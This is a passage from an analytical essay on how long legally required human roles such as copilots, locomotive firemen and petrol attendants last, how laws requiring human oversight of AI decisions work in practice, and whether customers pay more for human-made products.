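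EASA had already moved its rulemaking decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Its next annual programme, the *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), added twelve rulemaking tasks, none of them on smaller crews. The agency is still interested in automation, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different parts of aviation. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to stay at the research stage for some years because regulators do not support them.

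Pilots' unions welcomed the result. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association took it to mean that progress toward single-pilot airliners had stalled, at least for now. In the United States, ALPA (2022) had already called any reduction below two pilots an unacceptable risk.

American regulators have recently become stricter about requiring two pilots on some smaller jets. Since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). On September 28, 2026, the FAA announced that it would issue no more exemptions and would withdraw those still in force. It had found falsified records and improper training, and 13 of the 14 exemption holders it reviewed had already lost their exemptions or failed to renew them. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot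 Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) adds that when one pilot flew these jets, they had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for a single pilot.

Both groups of flights in that comparison had one pilot, so it cannot measure what a second pilot contributes. The result may reflect the aircraft, the poor training or both. Still, the exemptions were the closest thing to an experiment in removing a pilot from a two-pilot jet. When they ended after 42 years, the mandate was stronger than before.

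Nearly all airline flights will probably still have two pilots in 2035. If Europe decided in 2030 to allow one pilot at the controls, the change would apply only during cruise. Manufacturers would then have to certify the cockpits, and countries at the other end of each route would have to accept them. Better AI could shorten the engineering work, but it would do less to speed up the agreements between governments.

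### Firemen on locomotives without a fire

The fireman on a steam locomotive shovelled coal and kept up the boiler pressure. Diesels have no boiler to tend, but American railways agreed in 1937 to keep a fireman on most of their larger ones. The union defended the post as a second lookout, much as pilots later defended the third seat in the cockpit.

By the late 1950s, the railways were campaigning against the fireman's job as "featherbedding", or pay for unnecessary work. When the dispute threatened to cause a national strike in 1963, Congress imposed binding arbitration. The arbitrators allowed railways to abolish about 90% of firemen's posts on freight and yard diesels but protected many of the people who held them. A national agreement in 1972 phased out most of the remaining posts as firemen retired or moved to other jobs.

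Some states also had "full-crew" laws that set a minimum number of people on a train. California's voters repealed theirs in 1964. Arkansas still had its laws in 1968, when the US Supreme Court upheld them, so a railway could run the same train with a smaller crew on one side of a state border than on the other.

The Federal Railroad Administration later reopened the question of crew size. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a similar rule, with exceptions, in April 2024. Each decision came under a different president, and train technology had changed much less than the politics. Railways challenged the new rule in court.

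Accidents influenced the debate over train crew size even when they were poor evidence for larger crews. In 2013, a train with a crew of one was left unattended in Quebec, then ran away and killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic. That accident is relevant to crew size, though faulty braking was also to blame. Supporters of larger crews also cited the freight train that derailed and spilled toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, even though it had three people on board.

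A second crew member is cheap on a long train. A conductor paid $60 an hour on a train with 200 containers costs 30 cents per container-hour. A lorry driver paid $35 an hour usually moves one container, which works out to $35 per container-hour. Railways can therefore afford the legally required second crew member for a long time while lorries also have drivers. If lorries lose their drivers, rail loses much of its cost advantage, and repeal becomes more urgent for the railways even though their own crews haven't changed.

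### Petrol attendants and lift operators

In 1949, New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks, and Oregon did the same in 1951. The official reason was fire safety. According to local accounts, the New Jersey ban also followed lobbying by petrol stations that a self-service competitor had undercut.

The safety argument for banning self-service petrol weakened as other states allowed it without an obvious wave of fires, but the bans stayed. An attendant who costs $20 an hour and serves fifteen cars in that time, each buying twelve gallons, adds about 11 cents a gallon. This is roughly 3% of the price, similar to the second pilot's share of an air fare. In repeated polls, most New Jersey residents have said they like having someone else pump their petrol. Stations there compete mainly with one another, so the ban puts few of them at a disadvantage.

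Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service gasoline in stages. The state allowed self-service at night in rural counties from 2016 and all day in many of them from 2018, and suspended the ban during emergencies such as the pandemic. In August 2023, after 72 years, it allowed self-service everywhere. Stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at staffed and self-service pumps. The exemptions had given Oregonians years of evidence from their own state, which evidently persuaded them more than decades of evidence from elsewhere. New Jersey was then the only state with a general ban, which it had not repealed by 2025.

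Lift operators had a similar job but little legal protection. Push-button lifts existed by the 1890s, but passengers distrusted them, so large buildings kept their operators for another half-century. Some early building codes required an attendant. In September 1945, a strike by operators and other building staff in New York kept huge numbers of office workers from reaching their desks and gave landlords a strong reason to automate. The job almost vanished over the next few decades, as nothing obliged landlords to keep operators once tenants no longer minded riding without them.

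### Safety drivers

Self-driving vehicles went through the same process much faster. California's first testing rules, in 2014, required a person in the driver's seat. Less than four years later, in 2018, the state began to offer permits for testing without a driver.

Companies had a reason to want the safety-driver requirement removed, because the driver's pay can be a taxi's biggest single cost and a robotaxi with a safety driver saves none of it. Safety drivers also had no organised workforce that had held the job for decades, though taxi drivers and the Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, opposed driverless vehicles.

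Evidence also accumulates faster on roads than in the air, because minor crashes are common. By early 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported far fewer injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than would be expected with human drivers. The study was Waymo's own, but it covered enough miles for outsiders to argue about the details instead of waiting for data.

A bad accident can put human drivers back in robotaxis. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise resumed limited driving outside California in 2024 with people at the wheel, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service that December. Waymo continued without drivers because the state had suspended only Cruise's permits.

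US states have set different rules for self-driving lorries. A 2017 Texas law allowed vehicles to operate with nobody inside, and in spring 2025 the company Aurora started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorry's manufacturer, although Texas did not require one. In California, the governor vetoed bills passed in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving lorries. The state did not then allow such lorries on its roads, but in April 2025 its regulator proposed letting companies test them.

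A lorry driver's pay and benefits are roughly two-fifths of the cost of running the lorry. If removing the driver saved all of that, a haulier with drivers would have costs about 1.67 times those of its driverless rivals, and in the selection model its market share relative to theirs would halve in less than three years. If a second pilot adds 3% to an airline's costs, the same halving takes 47 years. A mandate makes the most difference where the human is expensive, which is also where the pressure to repeal it is greatest.

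### What predicts how long a mandate lasts

| Required role | Began | Latest major change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot on large US passenger aircraft | 1931 | Still required in 2026 |
| Fireman on larger US diesel locomotives (by agreement) | 1937 | Arbitrators allowed most posts to go in 1963 |
| Flight engineer on US aircraft above 80,000 pounds | 1948 | Rule ended for new types in 1965 |
| Petrol attendant in New Jersey | 1949 | No repeal by 2025 |
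| Petrol attendant in Oregon | 1951 | Self-service allowed statewide in 2023 |
| Safety driver in California test cars | 2014 | Driverless tests allowed from 2018 |
| Second person on most US trains | 2024 | Federal rule took effect in June 2024 |

Cost seems to affect how long these roles last. The longest-lived roles add a few per cent to the price, while the shortest-lived one cancelled most of the product's advantage. But firemen and flight engineers also added little to the cost per passenger or per ton, and their mandates lasted only 26 and 17 years. Customers don't complain about a small addition to the price, but an employer with thousands of such workers still notices the total wage bill.

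Evidence helps to explain why some mandates last longer than others. Firemen on diesel locomotives had no fire to tend, and jets with two pilots built up a good safety record while other jets still flew with a cockpit crew of three. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot. Petrol attendants are the exception, since their mandate survived for decades despite strong evidence that motorists can safely pump their own fuel. Evidence may be decisive only when someone with money at stake keeps presenting it to a regulator who has to respond. Petrol stations had little to gain from doing so, and voters liked the service.

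Unions have been better at delaying the end of a role than at preventing it. United's 737s kept a third crew member for more than a decade after the FAA had approved a crew of two, and firemen who lost their dispute in 1963 often kept their own jobs. Local markets also help protect required jobs because customers cannot easily buy from an unregulated rival, but this was not enough to save the jobs of lift operators, who worked in an extremely local market.

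Crashes before 1947 helped create the requirement for a flight engineer, and a long period with few crashes later made it easier to end. If a second pilot would have prevented an airliner crash, or even just seemed likely to have prevented it, that crash could preserve the two-pilot rule for a generation.

Seven cases are too few to establish how much each of these factors matters, especially since several tend to occur together, but they give a rough guide to how long new mandates might last. If a law required a person to approve every $20 online order, at $10 per approval, it would raise the price by 50% and probably not last long. A law requiring each large company to have human directors would add almost nothing to the cost of each sale and might last for a century, but it would not ensure that the directors controlled anything.

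The cases that come to mind are also a biased sample. Suppose legislators create 100 mandates in 1950, and each has a 5% chance of repeal every year. Half are repealed within 14 years, and only about two remain by 2026. Someone who looks for legally required human jobs that year would see only the two that have lasted 76 years, and would conclude that mandates last several times longer than they typically do.

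Some repealed mandates are famous because people fought over them, as they did over the firemen, but many more end with little public attention. After a copilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, so a member of the cabin crew had to step in whenever one pilot went to the toilet. The agency relaxed the advice the following year and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, though few passengers would have noticed either change.

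## Do laws requiring human oversight of AI keep humans in control?

Some laws now require a person to oversee an AI system's decisions. These laws are meant to determine who makes the final decision, whereas the rules for pilots and firemen kept a worker on board. So far they cover only a few kinds of decisions, and a company can comply with many of these laws even if its reviewers change almost none of the system's decisions.

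### From a signature to an informed refusal

Compliance can mean anything from signing a form to understanding a decision well enough to stop it.

| Level of compliance | What the person does | A rule it could satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Puts a name to the decision without examining it | Company law requiring a human director |
| Review | Looks at the decision but need not form an independent view | An Oklahoma insurance bill of 2026 |
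| Review with power to refuse | Can reject the decision, with or without time to examine it | California's 2026 law on dismissals |
| Informed review | Can reject the decision, and has the time and knowledge to tell when to | Washington's 2026 insurance law, in part |

People in a human-overseen firm must both understand its important decisions and be able to stop them, so only informed review fully qualifies as human oversight.

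Small differences in wording can separate these levels. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) compares the Oklahoma bill with one in Pennsylvania. Both would put a professional between the AI and the patient, but the Oklahoma reviewer could simply rely on the AI's output. The Pennsylvania reviewer would have to read the patient's records, document the assessment and use independent judgement before refusing cover. Neither bill had become law by July 2026.

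### What the laws demand

The European Union's AI Act has one of the most detailed rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The makers must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The Commission's *Article 26* requires companies using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

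Article 14 comes close to informed review on paper, but it gives people the means to intervene without requiring them to approve each decision before it takes effect. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border control.

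The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes hiring and dismissal, credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance. It has no general entry for running a company. An AI could choose a manufacturer's products, suppliers and prices, and decide which rivals to buy, without Article 14 requiring anyone to oversee it.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and they will start in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

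California's SB 947 is narrower and takes effect sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and from July 2027 it will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer who relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, and must not use a result the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

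However, the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data that produced it. If a faulty door scanner recorded a punctual worker as late, the attendance score will match the log it was based on, even though both are wrong. The statute also does not define "primarily", although an employer that has used an automated system must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

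Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Even the narrower law could affect many workplaces. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported having at least one algorithmic management tool.

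Health insurance rules require somewhat more of the reviewer. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four states' recent laws, of which Washington's is the most specific. Since June 2026, only a licensed health professional there may refuse a treatment request as medically unnecessary, and only after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The state can audit the AI, and insurers must report what share of their refusals were made with its help. From January 2027, Utah will require reviewers to exercise independent medical judgement. These laws mainly restrict refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve requests without a doctor.

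Other rules limit what AI may do in medical care. From 2027, California will bar hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. In therapy, the limits vary by state. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that Nevada generally limits therapists to administrative uses of AI, while Colorado and Maine let it draft treatment plans for a clinician to approve. Illinois passed a ban on AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, according to Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots*.

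Colorado also bars AI from holding a therapeutic conversation with a client unless the provider takes part in real time, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. The therapist's working hours therefore limit how many clients the AI can treat, which a rule requiring only the therapist's signature would not do.

Company law comes closest to regulating who runs a firm. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, not another company. Germany applies the same rule to the management boards of its stock corporations, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. These rules give courts somebody to hold responsible, but they don't require directors to approve each important decision, and boards have always delegated most of the work.

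Some businesses may not need directors. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company in some American states could end up with no human members and an operating agreement that leaves its decisions to software. Other lawyers dispute his reading. A founder who can easily find a compliant human director has little need for this arrangement.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

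In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to review claims. It compared each claim with a list of approved tests and procedures for the patient's diagnosis, then passed mismatches to a doctor, who could refuse them in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

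That comes to 100 hours of work. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the job was to click and submit, which took about ten seconds for fifty claims. Every refusal had a qualified person's name on it, and those doctors presumably could have overruled the software.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that patients had already received the care. Its chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said that AI does not power the process, as WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026) reports. PxDx could be a fairly simple matching program, in which case a law that restricts only "AI" might not cover the best-known example of the practice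 it is meant to stop.

Many companies are not ready to show that a review happened. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that compliance teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Haste explains only part of the problem, because people often follow bad advice even when they are trying to do well. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Those without an automated aid missed 3% of the events they were supposed to notice, while those with an aid that was usually right missed 41% of the events it failed to flag.

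Experts also defer to AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, and even the most experienced got only 46% right.

Other estimates are smaller. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues of medical and other studies found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The size of the effect depends on the task, how people see the advice, and whether they would have made the same mistake without it.

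Newer AI has not removed the bias, and training may not either. In a small 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with help from ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received error-free advice. In a larger American experiment on hiring the same year, Kyra Wilson and colleagues found that people followed severely racially biased AI recommendations up to 90% of the time.

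Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave reasoning puzzles to people who could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. On those figures, having the AI improves a person's average score if it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because

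25 × *p* = 15 × (1 − *p*) when *p* = 0.375

So relying on the AI can be sensible for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, but it is a bad habit for an overseer, who contributes only when the AI is wrong.

Those cases are also harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target, as airport screeners do. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because users come to trust them. As an AI manager improved, it would then make fewer errors, but its reviewer would catch a smaller share of them.

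Human reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to disagree with an AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, they found a growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics adopted it. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

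Human overseers sometimes catch an AI system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The software showed them some miscalculated scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could read the report and the family's history themselves, which a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary cannot do.

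### Green's critique

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion from earlier research of this kind, arguing that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

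Green also argued that human oversight policies do harm. A city might reject a flawed algorithm that acted alone but accept the same algorithm once an official has to approve its results. If the official rarely corrects anything, residents get the flawed decisions anyway, and the city and the vendor can blame the official when one goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence for public approval.

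His second point applies almost unchanged to companies. A board that would never let an AI sign contracts alone may let it do so once a junior employee has to click "approve". But Green wrote about governments, and the public cannot vote on how a private firm chooses its suppliers, so a regulator or an insurer would have to demand the evidence instead.

The evidence against human review also doesn't support a conclusion as strong as his. Even a poor reviewer can save more money than she costs when errors are expensive enough, and most of the experiments tested reviewers under existing conditions, which a law could change.

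### The human frontman

Byrnes objects that a human frontman could sign for an AI-run company, and there is plenty of precedent for such frontmen. In the 1990s, Philip Croshaw, a resident of Sark in the Channel Islands, was a director of more than 1,300 British companies. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year, he could have given each company about an hour and a half a year. An English court eventually disqualified him, but by then the companies had met the requirement to have a director for years.

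It can be hard to tell from a firm's records whether its reviewer checks the AI's decisions or just approves them all. If an AI errs once in a thousand decisions on average and a diligent reviewer catches 80% of its errors, she will refuse an average of 0.8 decisions per thousand. She has a 45% chance of refusing none of the next thousand. A reviewer who approves everything would also refuse none, so a record with no refusals does little to show which kind of reviewer the firm has.

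Courts have sometimes treated a decision as automated even though humans were formally involved. The EU's data protection law has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing since 2018. Uber argued that its staff had taken part when it dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court held that an agency that calculates credit scores is making an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. Both cases were brought by people who knew that a decision had harmed them. Nobody has a comparable reason to sue when an AI picks a company's strategy and a human approves it in name only.

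### Making the review real

A law can make it riskier to be a frontman by making reviewers or directors personally liable. Some evidence suggests that this changes behaviour. In a follow-up to the cockpit experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those students made fewer automation errors.

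Enforcing liability in court is harder. When the Weavering hedge fund collapsed in 2009, two of its directors were the founder's brother and elderly stepfather, who had signed whatever they were given. A Cayman Islands judge ordered them to pay $111 million, but the appeal court reversed the order in 2015 because the fund's own rules excused directors for anything short of wilful neglect. A legislature could forbid such exemptions, but liability would still not deter a frontman with no assets.

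Rich companies could also afford to compensate their frontmen for the risk. A director with a 1% chance each year of owing $10 million would want about $100,000 a year in return, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that sells $100 million of goods a year.

Limits on workload address the problem more directly. German law generally stops anyone from sitting on more than ten supervisory boards, which would have ruled out Croshaw's career. It also requires each company's articles or supervisory board to list types of transaction that need the board's consent. Reserving a similar list of decisions for people, and limiting how many each person may handle, would come much closer to protecting human control than only requiring human directors.

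The best evidence for limiting reviewers' workloads comes from hospitals. In 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse numbers in 27 public hospitals, with no more than four patients per nurse on average during the day. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) found that patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in those hospitals and did not fall significantly in 28 comparison hospitals. Nurses do far more than check decisions, so people who review AI decisions may not improve as much when their workload is lighter.

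American cervical cancer screening is closer to reviewing an AI's output. After reports that overworked technicians were missing cancers, Congress passed a law in 1988 under which nobody may examine more than 100 slides a day. Over eight hours, that allows 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the slides they judged normal. A professional society has since recommended more time per slide when a machine picks out the areas to look at, with an average of no more than 70 slides a day. The effect of the 100-slide limit is hard to measure because laboratories changed their methods in the same period.

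A reviewer can evade a minimum review time by leaving a file open without reading it. Delaying the AI's advice may work better. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide for themselves first or wait for the advice, but they also liked these versions of the system least.

An auditor can test whether a reviewer is paying attention by planting errors among the normal decisions, much as airports project fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. Out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate stops about 16 and a frontman who approves everything stops none, so even a small test is enough to tell them apart. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is between about 50% and 70%. A law could set a minimum catch rate and let firms work out how much time their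 reviewers need.

Planting errors might also make reviewers better. Wolfe and colleagues later found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they got feedback. But auditors can plant only mistakes they understand. If an AI's strategy is too complicated for anyone on the board, it may be too complicated for the auditor as well.

The larger the fine, the less often an auditor has to check. At $150 an hour, a doctor costs $25 for a ten-minute review and five cents for one of 1.2 seconds. An insurer that skips the longer review saves $24.95, so a $500 fine, the amount of California's civil penalty for each violation of its dismissal law, deters it only if the chance of being caught is above about 5%. With a $10,000 fine, a chance of one in 400 is enough. Without such enforcement, an insurer whose doctors spend ten minutes on each refusal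 pays 500 times as much for review as a rival whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds, and the law does not narrow that gap.

Legislators have so far been reluctant to impose that expense on everyday decisions. On the day he signed the dismissal law, Newsom vetoed a bill requiring clinicians to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions, partly because they would have had to approve routine screening results. A busy clinic may screen patients all day, far more often than an employer dismisses people.

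## Will customers pay more for human-made products?

A human-overseen firm can survive without patient owners or a law that binds its rivals if enough customers will pay extra for human work. The economist Thorstein Veblen thought this premium could be very large. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he compared a hand-wrought silver spoon, worth ten to twenty dollars, with an aluminium one that cost ten to twenty cents and might work just as well. If the silver spoon turned out to be a machine-made imitation, he wrote, its value to its owner would fall by 80–90%, even if only a trained eye could tell the difference.

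Veblen's premium for human-made goods was a guess. Researchers have since asked people to pay real money for human-made and machine-made goods. Most of the premiums they find are far smaller than his, and some are too small to detect.

### Three reasons to prefer human work

People may choose a human-made product because it is better, because they believe it is better, or because they value the fact that people made it. The first reason disappears if machine-made products become as good, and the second if customers try both products and notice no difference. The third could last no matter how good machine-made products become.

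Researchers can tell these reasons apart by hiding the maker from some buyers and naming it to others. Suppose that buyers state the most they would pay for two mugs, one made by a potter and the other by a machine:

| What buyers know | Potter's mug | Machine's mug | Potter's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the makers | $10 | $11 | −$1 |
| Who made each mug | $14 | $10 | $4 |
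| Who made each mug, after a month's use | $13 | $11 | $2 |

Buyers who don't know which mug was made by a potter and which by a machine value the machine's $1 more, so the potter's is slightly worse. When buyers are told, they value the potter's mug $4 more, a change of $5. Some may be assuming that it will last longer, but a month's use corrects them, and the potter's advantage falls to $2. The mistaken belief therefore accounted for $2 of the $5 change, and the other $3 is what buyers will pay for a mug made by a person.

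The method fails if buyers can guess the maker. Let *a* be the probability they give that the potter's mug is human-made, and *b* the probability they give that the machine's mug is. The gap with the makers hidden is then roughly

quality difference + (*a* − *b*) × effect of naming the makers

If *a* is 70% and *b* is 30%, the potter appears to be $1 ahead even when nobody has named the makers, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the potter's mug is better.

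People are bad at guessing whether a picture was made by a human. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and chose a favourite. They tended to believe that a person had made their favourite, whether or not one had. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% picked an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of the most positive. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of people chose an AI-generated favourite that they thought was human-made. Without a reliable label, someone who wants to support human artists can easily end up paying for AI-generated work.

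### Computer games designed with and without people

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, October 2026) is the most direct test of all three reasons. It set up a small market for computer games with 1,025 Americans recruited online.

In Study 1, 296 people each redesigned three plain black-and-white games, such as one that resembled Tetris. They typed instructions to an AI coding agent, tried out the result and asked for changes, over three rounds. For the competing games, an AI model wrote a single paragraph of ideas and the same coding agent built a game from it. The researchers deliberately handicapped the AI model by giving it the same prompt every time and not letting it test the game or ask for changes.

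The same 296 people then became the customers. After testing a redesigned game, each stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain original. The computer drew a random price between $0 and $1, and they bought the game at that price if it was below their maximum. Customers do best to answer honestly under this rule, because they may miss a bargain if they answer too low and overpay if they answer too high.

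On average, customers would pay 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In Study 2, the researchers recruited 180 people with creative jobs, 51 of whom worked in the video game industry, and in Study 3 they offered these professionals' games to 549 new customers. The AI still outperformed the professionals by 0.16 standard deviations, about half its lead over the amateurs in Study 1.

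Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. One possible reason is that the AI can produce ideas with almost no effort. Its instructions to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game and amateurs 60. Outstanding human designers could sustain a small market for human work even if the average designer was mediocre, but the researchers looked for a group whose games beat the AI's best and found none.

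Amateur designers predicted that the AI's game would fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. People who had watched the AI at work later made somewhat better games, though still worse than the AI's, and took slightly less pride in them.

Telling customers who had designed each game barely changed how much more they paid for the AI's games. In the two studies combined, the AI's games fetched 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones when customers did not know the designer, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Customers who saw the labels had noticed them, and correctly recalled who had designed 92.8% of the games. Those who saw no labels could not tell the two kinds of game apart. They put the chance that a game was human-designed at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2%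 for the human ones. Knowing that their money would go to the designer also made no difference.

The data still do not rule out a modest premium. The reported *p*-value for the 0.8-cent change is 0.79, which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 5-cent penalty for the human designers to a 7-cent premium. Seven cents is nearly a fifth of the 37-cent price, and would cover costs almost 1.2 times those of an automated competitor.

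The average premium can also be small even when a minority of customers would pay much more for human-made products. If a tenth of customers would pay double for a human-designed game and the rest would pay nothing extra, the average premium would be 10%, which this experiment could easily miss. Yet a studio that sold only to that tenth could survive with a cost gap of 1.5.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that their designers worked for minutes rather than weeks, and that customers paid cents for about a minute of play. They expect the results to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars, such as music and books. They also acknowledge that getting to know a particular maker might create a preference that a label cannot.

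The label may also have been weak, because it described a person "who worked with an AI" and the AI had written all the code. Someone who pays extra for a hand-thrown bowl might see little craft in 60 words of typed instructions. But many human-overseen firms would work this way, with machines doing the labour under human direction, and these customers showed no sign of paying extra for human direction alone.

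### What people say and what they pay

The market for human work looks much larger in surveys. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people, mostly students, whether they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work, and 72.9% said yes. The researchers did not ask how much more, and nobody had to pay anything.

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) compared opinions with payments directly. The researchers gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half were led to believe that Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. The story stopped at a turning point in the plot, and the researchers asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the rest.

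Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they offered only 0.2 cents less to finish it, when the average offer was about 18 cents, and were willing to work for almost exactly as long. They also spent about as much time reading.

This may overstate how far payments depart from opinions. Across all readers, a rise of one standard deviation in ratings went with an extra 4.8 cents of payment, so the drop in ratings would predict a fall in payment of only about 1.3 cents. Abel and Johnson could rule out an effect above 0.18 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the bids was 15 cents, which is plausible on a 50-cent scale, the label reduced payments by less than 2.7 cents. Readers may therefore have paid 1.3 cents less, as their ratings implied, without the experiment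 detecting it. A 7% premium would help a firm with small oversight costs, but it won't save one whose costs are twice its rival's.

After bidding, 36.6% of people said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. In this group, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but still had almost no effect on bids. If the average concealed a minority willing to pay more for human writing, the label should have lowered this group's bids.

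People can sincerely hold such a view without acting on it. A survey question is about human writing in general, while a bid is for one particular story whose ending the reader wants to know. People can tell a researcher that writers deserve support without spending any money, and those who say they would pay more may mean only a penny more. Abel and Johnson add that their readers bid in private, whereas people may buy a human-written book partly to be seen buying it. Their readers were also already halfway through the story, and someone who dislikes AI writing might never have started it.

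Ratings can fail to predict what people will pay, even when they aren't choosing between human-made and AI-made products. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate answers from four unnamed AI models and bid for access to them. The participants had consistent tastes in style but did not bid significantly more for the answers they found more attractive. A rating scale lets people record small preferences they would not spend money on.

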